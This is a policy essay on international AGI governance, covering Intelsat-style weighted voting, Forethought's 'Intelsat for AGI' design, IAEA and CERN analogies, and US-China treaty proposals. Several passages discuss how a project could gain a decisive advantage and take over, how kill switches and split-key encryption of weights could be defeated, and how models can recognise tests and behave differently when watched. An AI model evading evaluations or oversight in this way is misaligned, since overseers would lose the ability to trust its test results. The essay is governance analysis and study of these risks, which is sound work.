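Brookings' *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75* defends weighted voting because the weights can follow changes in the world economy, whereas the Security Council's vetoes stay with the five countries that received them in 1945. Intelsat's weights could adjust in this way after 1973, because they changed with members' use of the satellites, without anyone's approval. At the IMF, members with 85% of the votes must agree to change the weights, so the United States can block any change that would end its veto.

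A promise to review the terms does not explain the difference. The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, and many reviews have left the veto unchanged. In both organisations the old terms continued until the members agreed on new ones, so the United States could have prolonged the Intelsat talks for much longer than it did.

But Intelsat's other members had better alternatives than IMF members do. By 1969 the Europeans were developing their own satellites, and the United States wanted to keep them in a single global system. A country that has run out of foreign currency has few other places to borrow, and governments that resent the IMF's voting rules have mostly stayed in it. The United States also gave up less in Intelsat than it would by giving up its IMF veto, because its armed forces had separate satellites and its companies still led the industry.

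Hadshar recommends Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI, partly because its early rules gave the United States the main say while leaving its allies some influence. Allies in such a project might find it harder to get the terms changed later than Intelsat's European members did, because they may have no prospect of catching up once a project to build superintelligence succeeds. The Europeans of 1964 expected to catch up in satellites within a decade or so.

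## A US-led AGI project as a possible world government

The country that led a successful project to build superintelligence might be able to govern the world without a treaty authorising it to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government even if nobody had planned one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very capable AI, has also designed an international project, "Intelsat for AGI", in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. That project could lead to something like the AI 2027 ending, except that America's allies would have votes from the start.

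Forethought presents all this as work in progress from a line of research it doesn't currently plan to continue, and calls its recommendations "weakly held". It argues only that the chance of a world government makes certain features of a project more desirable. Other considerations might outweigh this.

### How a project could come to govern

If developers can align AGI, they have to decide what it should value and whose instructions it should follow. Developers write this down in a document called a constitution or model specification. No such document covers every case, so someone has to settle the unclear ones and approve changes. Forethought thinks the most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and any later systems the project built.

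A large enough intelligence explosion would soon take the project from AGI to superintelligence and give it a decisive strategic advantage, which the United States lacked in 1946. Forethought takes the term "decisive strategic advantage" from a 2014 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

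At that point the board would decide what happened to the world. It could share its power by publishing the models or by giving political leaders the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but nobody could force it to. The board would have no legal authority over Brazil or France, though neither could defy it for long. Legal authority might come later, if the board invited countries to join an organisation and they saw no point in refusing. AI 2027 also has power come first and legal authority later.

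### What would break the argument

The board can govern through its AI only if alignment works and the people who train the AI do what the board wants. An engineer or executive might secretly make the AI loyal to someone else. If an American company did the training, a US president might order the company to ignore the board's foreign members. Forethought worries about a similar problem in private companies, where a chief executive could outwit or ignore the directors and shareholders.

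The decisive advantage depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. At the normal pace of research, a six-month lead amounts to half a year of progress. If AI makes research ten times faster, the same lead amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. However, a rival that had its own intelligence explosion would still reach the leader's present level six months later, so the leader would have about six months to disarm it or shut it down. If progress were slow, or depended on factories that take years to build, the leader could achieve very little in that time.

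Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" but admits that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be. The newsletter version of Forethought's proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, is more doubtful in a footnote. It says an explosion driven by software alone, without more chips, now seems more likely to be relatively muted, and it gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for an international project, and the first also makes a decisive advantage less likely.

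Other governments could also intervene before the advantage became decisive. A private company is the easiest project to stop, because its own government can monitor and seize it. A government's project is harder to stop, but Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they got the model weights. The chip threat is plausible because few firms make those parts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports useful for making bombs, has between six and 59 manufacturers. But chips already in American data centres would keep working, so an embargo would have to begin well before the intelligence explosion to have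 much effect.

A project that included the chip-making countries would be much less exposed to this threat. Forethought recommends sharing control among several governments mainly as a protection against dictatorship. But sharing control would also bring in some of the countries most able to stop the project, which would make the project more likely to end up governing the world.

### The Intelsat for AGI design

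Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the organisation and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The organisation would have nine founding countries. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which all have essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, is left out to make it easier for China to join later, though Taiwan could buy a share under the name "Chinese Taipei".

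Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4) without the project's approval. They would also have to let the project check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead to pause for a few months at dangerous moments.

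Ownership determines the votes. The United States gets 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Countries and companies outside the founding group can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies get no votes.

The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give America's partners real influence over a few decisions and let the United States "call the shots day to day". A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had verifiably not trained very large models without permission and had not attacked a member. It would get a fraction of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

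The treaty is meant to be temporary, like the first Intelsat agreement. Members must make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought reasons that people will design a better system with more time and help from AGI. But the draft does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline, and the project could gain a decisive advantage long before the five years end.

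### Counting the votes

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The others have only 48% between them, so nothing could pass without US support.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If every share carries a vote, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need, so when they all agree, the holders of the other 33% can't block them. America's eight partners hold an average of 1.9 points each, so if one of them refused, the United States would probably have to find votes outside the founding group.

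These figures change if some shares have no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the votes were recalculated without it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. The same would be true on the project's first day, before it had sold any of that 23%. The United States reaches exactly two thirds (52/78) once 22 of the 100 points are excluded.

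| Shares that carry votes | Total | US share | Share of all nine founders | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| The founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The draft treaty does not settle which row is right. It makes votes proportional to ownership and denies them to companies, but doesn't specify whether company shares still count towards the total. If they don't, the United States could make every decision alone. If they do, a major decision would need 66.7 of the 77 points that can vote, or about 87% of them, so America's eight partners, with 15 points, could block it together.

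It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. Forethought limits board seats to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If every country shared in the reserve, even India would get only about 0.9% from it.

Forethought's summary of the design includes a second safeguard that requires two thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, however many votes it had. This is a much stronger check than the vote shares, but the draft treaty leaves it out. Major decisions under the treaty include deploying a model, limiting what the AI's constitution may contain, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty itself. With 67.5% of the votes and no rule about founders, the United States could rewrite the whole treaty alone.

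The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed margin of votes beyond those of its largest member. Intelsat for AGI could easily copy that rule or put the missing safeguard into the treaty. Without either change, the claim that allies could restrain the United States on major decisions is not secure.

### Why the United States might agree

Forethought expects the United States to gain money, foreign researchers and a safer supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Hadshar thinks allies have more bargaining power over AGI than they had over satellites because the United States depends on them more.

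Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is near and that they could lose all their power. The threats might not need to be very credible either, because the allies would be asking for so little. That seems right for the weaker versions of the design. But the belief that superintelligence is near, which would make allies bargain harder, could also make American leaders less willing to share it, because they would see much more value in controlling it alone.

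### The case for a coalition of democracies

Forethought compares its design with a UN-led global project. It accepts that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but thinks it would be less feasible, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council. The United States would have to give up a lot of power in a global democracy, and Forethought fears that pushing for one might lead the country to build AGI alone.

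Feasibility is the best of these arguments, since no American government has come close to accepting a world body in which it could be outvoted on everything. The argument about dictatorship is weaker. Forethought supposes, for illustration, that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of being inclined towards authoritarian rule. If n leaders would have to conspire to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all of them are so inclined is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders.

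This assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another, but a war or an economic crisis could affect many democracies at once. Suppose each leader has a 60% chance of being authoritarian in a crisis and a 10% chance otherwise, and the chance of a crisis is one in five. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all four are authoritarian is now about 2.6%, sixteen times higher. More importantly, n might be one. If the United States could make major decisions alone, or take over the data centres on its territory, its allies' good intentions would not help and the risk would return to 20%.

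Forethought also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one person to a hundred million means representing 10⁸ times as many people, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion means representing only about ten times as many. This is a strange way to measure diversity, because it counts people rather than moral traditions. The nine founders have about 770 million people, roughly 9% of the world, and are all fairly rich countries allied with the United States. The other 91% include nearly all of the world's Hindus and Muslims and nearly everyone in Africa, so adding them would bring in many more moral traditions than adding another hundred million Americans.

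The most controversial argument is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. By Forethought's figures, 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the eight countries Forethought considered most likely to join an AGI project.

The survey comes from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. Weighting by population is a reasonable way to imagine a world electorate, but it makes the result depend heavily on India, and the survey didn't cover China.

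People also counted as supporters if they approved of either a strong leader or military rule, even if they liked democracy too. Many evidently did, since Pew Research Center (2024) found that majorities in every country thought representative democracy was a good system, with a median of 77%. When Pew asked people what would improve their democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it. The survey gives some reason to worry about what a world electorate might accept, but it is weak evidence that that electorate would choose a dictator.

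Some readers of Forethought's essay doubted that democracies could be trusted with this much power either. One pointed out that elected governments have never been tested when their members could seize so much power so quickly. Another feared that people in every member country would start voting in national elections with the world government in mind, so that one political movement could capture all those countries' governments at once.

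### China and the rest of the world

Forethought calls its list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the list as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Forethought would invite China to buy a share but not to be a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse to accept China as one.

To stay in good standing, China would have to stop training its largest models, and prove that it had, while a project run by the United States and its allies went on to build superintelligence. The Soviet Union refused much the same demand in the Baruch Plan. China would be offered more than the Soviet Union was, including profits and access to AI. But the project's promise to respect China's sovereignty would matter most after the project had gained a decisive advantage, when China could no longer enforce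 it.

In Belfield's account, a country that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or try to coerce the United States with anything from sanctions and cyberattacks to threats of military strikes. Forethought agrees that the prospect of a world government makes theft, attacks and careless racing more likely, so it wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible reassurances.

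Including allies might reassure China a little. Belfield argues that the United States would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing, and that a joint project would produce risk assessments and test results that it could partly share with rivals. The allies' involvement would reassure China more if they depended less on the United States. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and China would not naturally trust any of the nine founders to protect its interests.

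### Would the kill switches bind the host?

The design has three physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allows, the weights would also be encrypted, with each founder holding part of the key. Forethought suggests secret sharing, which can split a key so that any six of the nine parts unlock the weights and any five reveal nothing.

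The draft treaty places half the computing power outside the United States but leaves out the switches and the split weights, both of which the United States might reject. Forethought writes of the switches, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this", and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States seized control under that version, its partners could destroy the half of the computing power outside its borders, but the American half would survive.

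Even the stronger version would be hard to enforce against the country where the machines are. American soldiers or engineers could disconnect a switch, and a foreign government might have only minutes to decide whether to use it. Encryption protects stored weights well, but the computers must decrypt them to run the model, so anyone who controlled the building and the machines might be able to copy the weights. Hardware designed to keep the weights hidden during use could make this harder. If a superintelligence were already helping the United States, it would probably find weaknesses that the designers had missed.

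The switches would work best early, when the project still needed foreign chips and engineers and an American seizure would delay it by years. They could also give warning, since disabling one would be hard to explain innocently. But as the AI improves, the danger they are meant to prevent grows and they become easier to defeat.

### Two rival designs

In 2025 Bostrom proposed a different approach, the open global investment model. One or more companies, most likely American, would build AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. The United States would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. This is close to how AI development already works, so it would be quicker to set up than a new treaty-based organisation. It would also give foreigners some say, whereas a project owned only by the United States would exclude about 96% of the world's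 people.

Wealthier investors can buy more votes, however, so a poor country would have very little influence unless someone bought shares on its behalf. The promise not to nationalise would matter most when a company was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but its government would then have an overwhelming reason to take control, and Forethought expects that it would. The result could still be an American government project, set up in a hurry and without allies. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres abroad and giving groups of countries a way to shut them down, but these measures would face the same difficulties as the switches in Intelsat for AGI.

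Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies who paid more got more of the technology and earlier access to aircraft. The partnership would start with a pilot project, expand if it succeeded and eventually absorb rival projects. Its computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies.

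Belfield thinks the United States is unlikely to give allies formal votes because it would fear deadlock or defeat. It would instead consult them, and they could leave if they disliked a decision. Leaving would be a serious threat at first, since the project would need Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips, and British and Canadian researchers. Belfield also imagines the allies starting their own project, though Asian allies might lose American protection if they joined.

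Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private and a purely American project for legitimacy, safety, peace and protection against misuse, but below both for feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and the advantage in legitimacy is hard to reconcile with a structure in which only one member decides. Members' ability to leave would also lose most of its value once the AI was built. Britain and Canada, as Belfield notes, gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

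## Proposals for an international AI agency: the models in the literature

Most people who want AI governed internationally propose an agency with a limited job, such as reporting on risks or inspecting data centres, rather than a project that could end up ruling the world. They usually model the agency on an existing organisation. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders suggested modelling an agency for superintelligence on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea.

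Two papers from later that year organised the debate that followed. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four institutions that governments might need. In September, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorted 49 proposals, including those four, into seven models.

### Seven models and four institutions

| Model | What the body does | Existing example | Proposal for AI | Ho and colleagues' version |
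|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establishes what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A Global AI Observatory that records incidents and reports every year | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus | Helps governments agree on aims and informal norms | G20 | An International AI Organisation, hosted by a neutral country | None |
| Policy coordination | Aligns national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | An agency that certifies countries' AI regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
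| Enforcement | Prevents dangerous development or spread | IAEA | An authority that inspects superintelligence projects | The same organisation, if it monitors compliance |
| Emergency response | Warns of crises and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board | A Geotechnology Stability Board | None |
| Joint research | Pools money and scientists | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A single secure facility for advanced AI | AI Safety Project |
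| Sharing benefits | Gives poorer countries access | Gavi, which buys vaccines for them | A bargain in which the leader shares AI and others stop racing | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization appears twice because it would start by setting standards and might later check whether countries followed them. Ho and colleagues propose no separate emergency body, but they suggest that the Collaborative could use its own AI to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

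The scientific model requires the least of governments and has come closest to being adopted, since the UN now has a scientific panel on AI. The IPCC's reports take six or seven years, and Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent one from about 14,000 papers. Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), point out that an AI report prepared this way would be out of date by the time it was published.

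The proposal to certify countries, by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, has stronger enforcement. Countries would regulate their own companies, and an international agency would certify each country's regulation. Members would refuse AI from uncertified countries and products whose supply chains used that AI. The agency would not give orders, and foreign inspectors would not need to see companies' secrets. But closing a larger market is a stronger threat, so the United States would have more influence than its vote alone would give it.

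Researchers still use these categories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Ho and colleagues' four types, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) again takes the IAEA and the World Health Organization as models for checking compliance and responding to emergencies. Maas and Villalobos had found most of the proposals vague about the powers an agency would need. The main advance since 2023 has been working out what an inspector could measure.

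### What the IAEA does and what it cannot compel

The IAEA's inspections start from bookkeeping. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and reports each movement. At regular intervals the operator of a plant measures what is there and compares it with what the records predict. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

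A plant that began with 500 kg of plutonium, received 100 kg and shipped 80 kg should hold 520 kg. If it holds only 510 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

Measurement is never exact, however. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore does not rely on the accounts alone. Its inspectors also visit plants, monitor them with cameras, take samples from the surroundings and study satellite images.

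Most IAEA inspections take place at sites the country has declared. The agency can ask to see others, but it needs the government to let inspectors in. In 1993 North Korea refused them access to two undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement, gives inspectors wider access. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 and later of Iran's nuclear work depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

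When the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose serious penalties itself, so enforcement is left to the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally. The Board reported Syria in 2011, and the Council did nothing. Rost (2026) recounts in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the Board's June 2025 finding against Iran came years after the violations.

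A state can also withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries accept inspections, by giving 90 days' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

An agency that copied all this for AI would keep accounts of chips instead of plutonium, visit data centres and report violations to the Council. OpenAI's founders proposed an agency that could also require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. The IAEA cannot order a country to close a civilian reactor, so an "IAEA for superintelligence" would need powers that the IAEA has never had. Even its existing powers took forty years to acquire. The IAEA began work in 1957, became the NPT's inspector after 1968 and gained the Additional Protocol only in 1997.

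The NPT also treats its members unequally. The five permanent members of the Security Council may keep nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but it would make very little sense for AI, because the most dangerous systems will probably appear first in the leading countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. An agency that exempted both countries could inspect only about a tenth of that computing power.

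### Counting centrifuges and testing models

Rost's main objection to the nuclear analogy is that inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of uranium, but nobody can measure an AI's abilities in this way. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it can't, because a different question or better tools might bring the ability out. Unlike uranium, a model can also change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested, and Rost cites research in which models did this, recognising tests with up to 80% accuracy.

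If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no dangerous behaviour, the tester can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 3/n of such cases. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises 80% of those trials as tests and always behaves well in them, only 600 are informative and the limit rises to 1 in 200. If it recognises every test, the tester learns almost nothing about how it behaves elsewhere, however many trials there are.

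The usual reply is that inspectors could count chips. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make and which sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one researcher's conclusion that checks on chips could make the problem about as manageable as nuclear arms control has been, if governments develop the methods in time. Inspectors would need to check only that nobody had used enough chips to train a model above an agreed size, without having to know what any model could do.

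But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect than hidden uranium. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Anyone can also copy a finished model, which has no nuclear parallel. Chip counts also become a poorer measure of ability each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and an agency that watched only the largest data centres would miss it.

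Counting chips could therefore support a temporary limit on the largest projects much better than a permanent ban on a dangerous ability.

### Who would own the results of a "CERN for AI"

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

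Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would research how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would have its own engineers and a large supply of computing power, and would be open to governments, companies and independent groups. It would publish its safety findings. Members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

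Companies would still own most of the models and might refuse to lend them, since a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or learn how to build a rival. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers do some work without access to the weights, and using older models for research that has to examine a model's internals. They also worry that the project would draw safety experts away from the companies building the most advanced systems, where they may be most needed.

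Under other proposals, the agency would build its own AI. Philipp Slusallek, who directs a German AI research centre, wants data and knowledge to flow freely among the participants. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, called for a public facility that would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and make its results open source. That was a large number of chips in 2023, but by 2025 the American company xAI was running about twice as many at one site.

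CERN can publish its results because knowing the mass of the Higgs boson gives no country power over another. Having the weights of a very capable AI model might. If an international project published the weights, it would give that power to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse it. If it kept them secret, it would have to decide who could give the model instructions. Its board would then be in the position Forethought describes, with control over the AI and perhaps over much else.

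The proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would concentrate power in this way by design. It would run the world's only advanced AI facility and release discoveries only after showing that they were safe, while a global moratorium stopped everyone else from training models above a set size. This is close to the monopoly proposed in the Baruch Plan. The researcher Daniel Dewey, who considered a similar monopoly, admitted that it might be politically impossible.

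CERN's voting rule would be another obstacle. The United States would supply most of the chips and much of the talent but have the same vote as Portugal, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that. Intelsat for AGI gives the United States 52% of the votes, which is roughly what a joint project might have to offer. Such a project would have little in common with CERN except the pooled money.

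### One agency or a regime complex

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, with none in charge of the others. The one for climate policy consists of treaties, the IPCC, several funds, development banks and networks of cities. Klein and Patrick expect one to form for AI too, because the problems are varied and the great powers agree on little.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, set out the choice between one central body and several separate ones before the proposals of 2023. They thought efficiency and political power favoured a central body. One agency can apply one rule, and companies cannot choose the body with the easiest standards, as they can now among four organisations that write technical standards for AI. Small countries and charities would also have fewer meetings to attend. In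 a crisis, an agency with its own inspectors and a voting rule could act while separate bodies were still working out which of them was responsible.

But negotiating the agency could take many years. Cihon and colleagues warned that locking in a bad design might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, add that a central body's mandate tends to be brittle, a serious fault when the technology changes so fast. They also think an AI agency would be easier for industry to capture than the IAEA was, because large companies have so much money at stake in its decisions.

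Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing institutions, with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supplying expert guidance for now. Their best evidence is climate policy. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a strong global agreement, governments made more progress by encouraging action at many levels. Their own account of AI is less encouraging. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the policies into practice. All G20 members support "fairness" in AI, but China, which is a member, permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity.

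Partial compliance also does more good in climate policy than in some kinds of AI policy. Cutting a tonne of carbon emissions in Chile helps even if Russia cuts nothing, whereas a ban on building superintelligence might fail completely if one capable country ignored it. A regime complex seems the better choice for medical software, biased algorithms or technical standards, but the case for a single authority is much stronger for the few most dangerous projects, and it would need to cover far fewer places. Roberts and colleagues accept that China, the European Union and the United States might be able to control the main risks between them, though they doubt that the three would agree.

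A dominant member could do well under either arrangement. In a central agency it could seek a veto or a large share of the votes. In a regime complex it could take each subject to the body where it was strongest, or start a new one with friendly countries. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows that a small group can write rules that most of the world follows. It is not based on a treaty, but banks avoid countries on its blacklist, and the IMF and the Security Council have accepted its standards. Klein and Patrick suggest a similar body to rate countries' AI regulation, but warn that China and its partners could respond with a rival one.

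### From advice to command

The models differ most in what would happen to a country that refused to cooperate.

| Level of power | Model | What a country that refuses would face |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Scientific consensus | An embarrassing report |
| Persuasion | Political consensus, emergency response | Criticism and public warnings |
| Reward | Sharing benefits, ordinary joint research | Loss of access to technology |
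| Market pressure | Policy coordination with certification | Closed markets |
| Inspection | Enforcement on the IAEA's pattern | A report to the Security Council |
| Monopoly | Joint research with a ban on rivals | A ban on its own advanced projects |
| Command | The strongest enforcement proposals | Forced closure of its projects |

Only the last two models come near world government. The futurist Alexey Turchin and colleagues described a UN-backed agency to control AI as "functionally equivalent to a world government", though one designed only to contain AI. Another proposal would give a "global watchdog" the legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build AGI. A third would back its agency with force in extreme cases, authorised by the Security Council under Chapter VII. This would work against a small country, but a country with a veto could block it.

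To turn an agency like the IAEA into a world government for AI, its members would have to make its rules binding on every state and give up the right to leave. Its inspectors would need the right to enter any site without the host country's permission. The agency would also need the power to order a project stopped and to enforce that order without any single country having a veto. It could leave everything else, including ordinary software, to its members.

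An international agency might be able to enforce its rules without an army. Gomes describes chips that would slow down or stop if their operating licence expired, and a group of states could jointly set the rules for renewing it. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down a data centre remotely, at least after the new chips had replaced the old ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, so the US government could probably block such a scheme or demand a large share of control.

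## Treaties led by the United States and China

An agency that could switch off other countries' AI chips would need the cooperation of the two countries that have most of them. Two detailed plans would put the United States and China jointly in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing AI from wiping out humanity, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would stop everyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would let AI keep improving, but slowly and in view of both governments. In *Plan A* the President offers China a deal, whereas in *AI 2027*, which four of *Plan A*'s six authors also wrote, the President chooses to race China.

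### MIRI's council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that any country could join. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern it. Both countries would have to agree to every new decision. They would set policy, pay for the regular budget and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term.

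The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits on AI. Either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The Director-General could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Other members would have no vote on the Council, though it could invite some of them to join its debates. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful countries to ask for seats and leave the decision to negotiation. Scher and colleagues prefer a small Council because it could change the rules quickly.

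Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI. Some models had already passed that level by 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as many operations to train. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. A French university training a model of this size in Paris would therefore need permission from both countries. Smaller runs would need no approval, and the Technical Body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

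The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The draft lets people own sixteen Nvidia H100 chips without supervision. These cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could do that many operations in about a week. Governments would therefore have to watch researchers as well as chips, through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

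The consensus rule is safest if the treaty's limits don't need to change. If the two countries quarreled but stayed in the treaty, the ban would continue, because both would have to agree to lift it. But if algorithms improved despite the research limits, the Council would have to lower the 10²⁴ threshold, which either country could block.

### Outsiders and members that leave

Scher and colleagues want the ban to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

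Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. They would also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent the development of superintelligence in those countries. These efforts would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, though the coalition could end that access too. Since a country could not escape the ban by refusing to sign, the coalition would come close to being a world government for advanced AI.

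The draft includes safeguards against the dangers of withdrawal. A country could join, build chip factories with other members' machines and then leave, so any transfer of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of the whole Council, which would consider the risk of the buyer withdrawing. The Council could also cap annual world production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile enough to build superintelligence soon after leaving.

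A country that left would presumably be treated the same as one that had never joined, so the option to leave would do little to protect a small country. But if the United States or China left, the agreement would probably collapse.

### Plan A's shared control of chips

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to both scenarios, describes the plan's first three steps. The United States and China would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. They would then trace the chips already in use through sales records and the large amounts of electricity that large data centres consume. Finally, they would move nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that each country could inspect on the other's territory.

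The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Even if China hid the other 1.5% of its chips and used them for a secret military project, the project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

However, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, by the estimates Gomes cites. If each country hid 1.5% of its own, the American secret project would be about five times as large as the Chinese one, with computing power equal to about a thirteenth of China's total. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter checks on the United States than it accepted itself.

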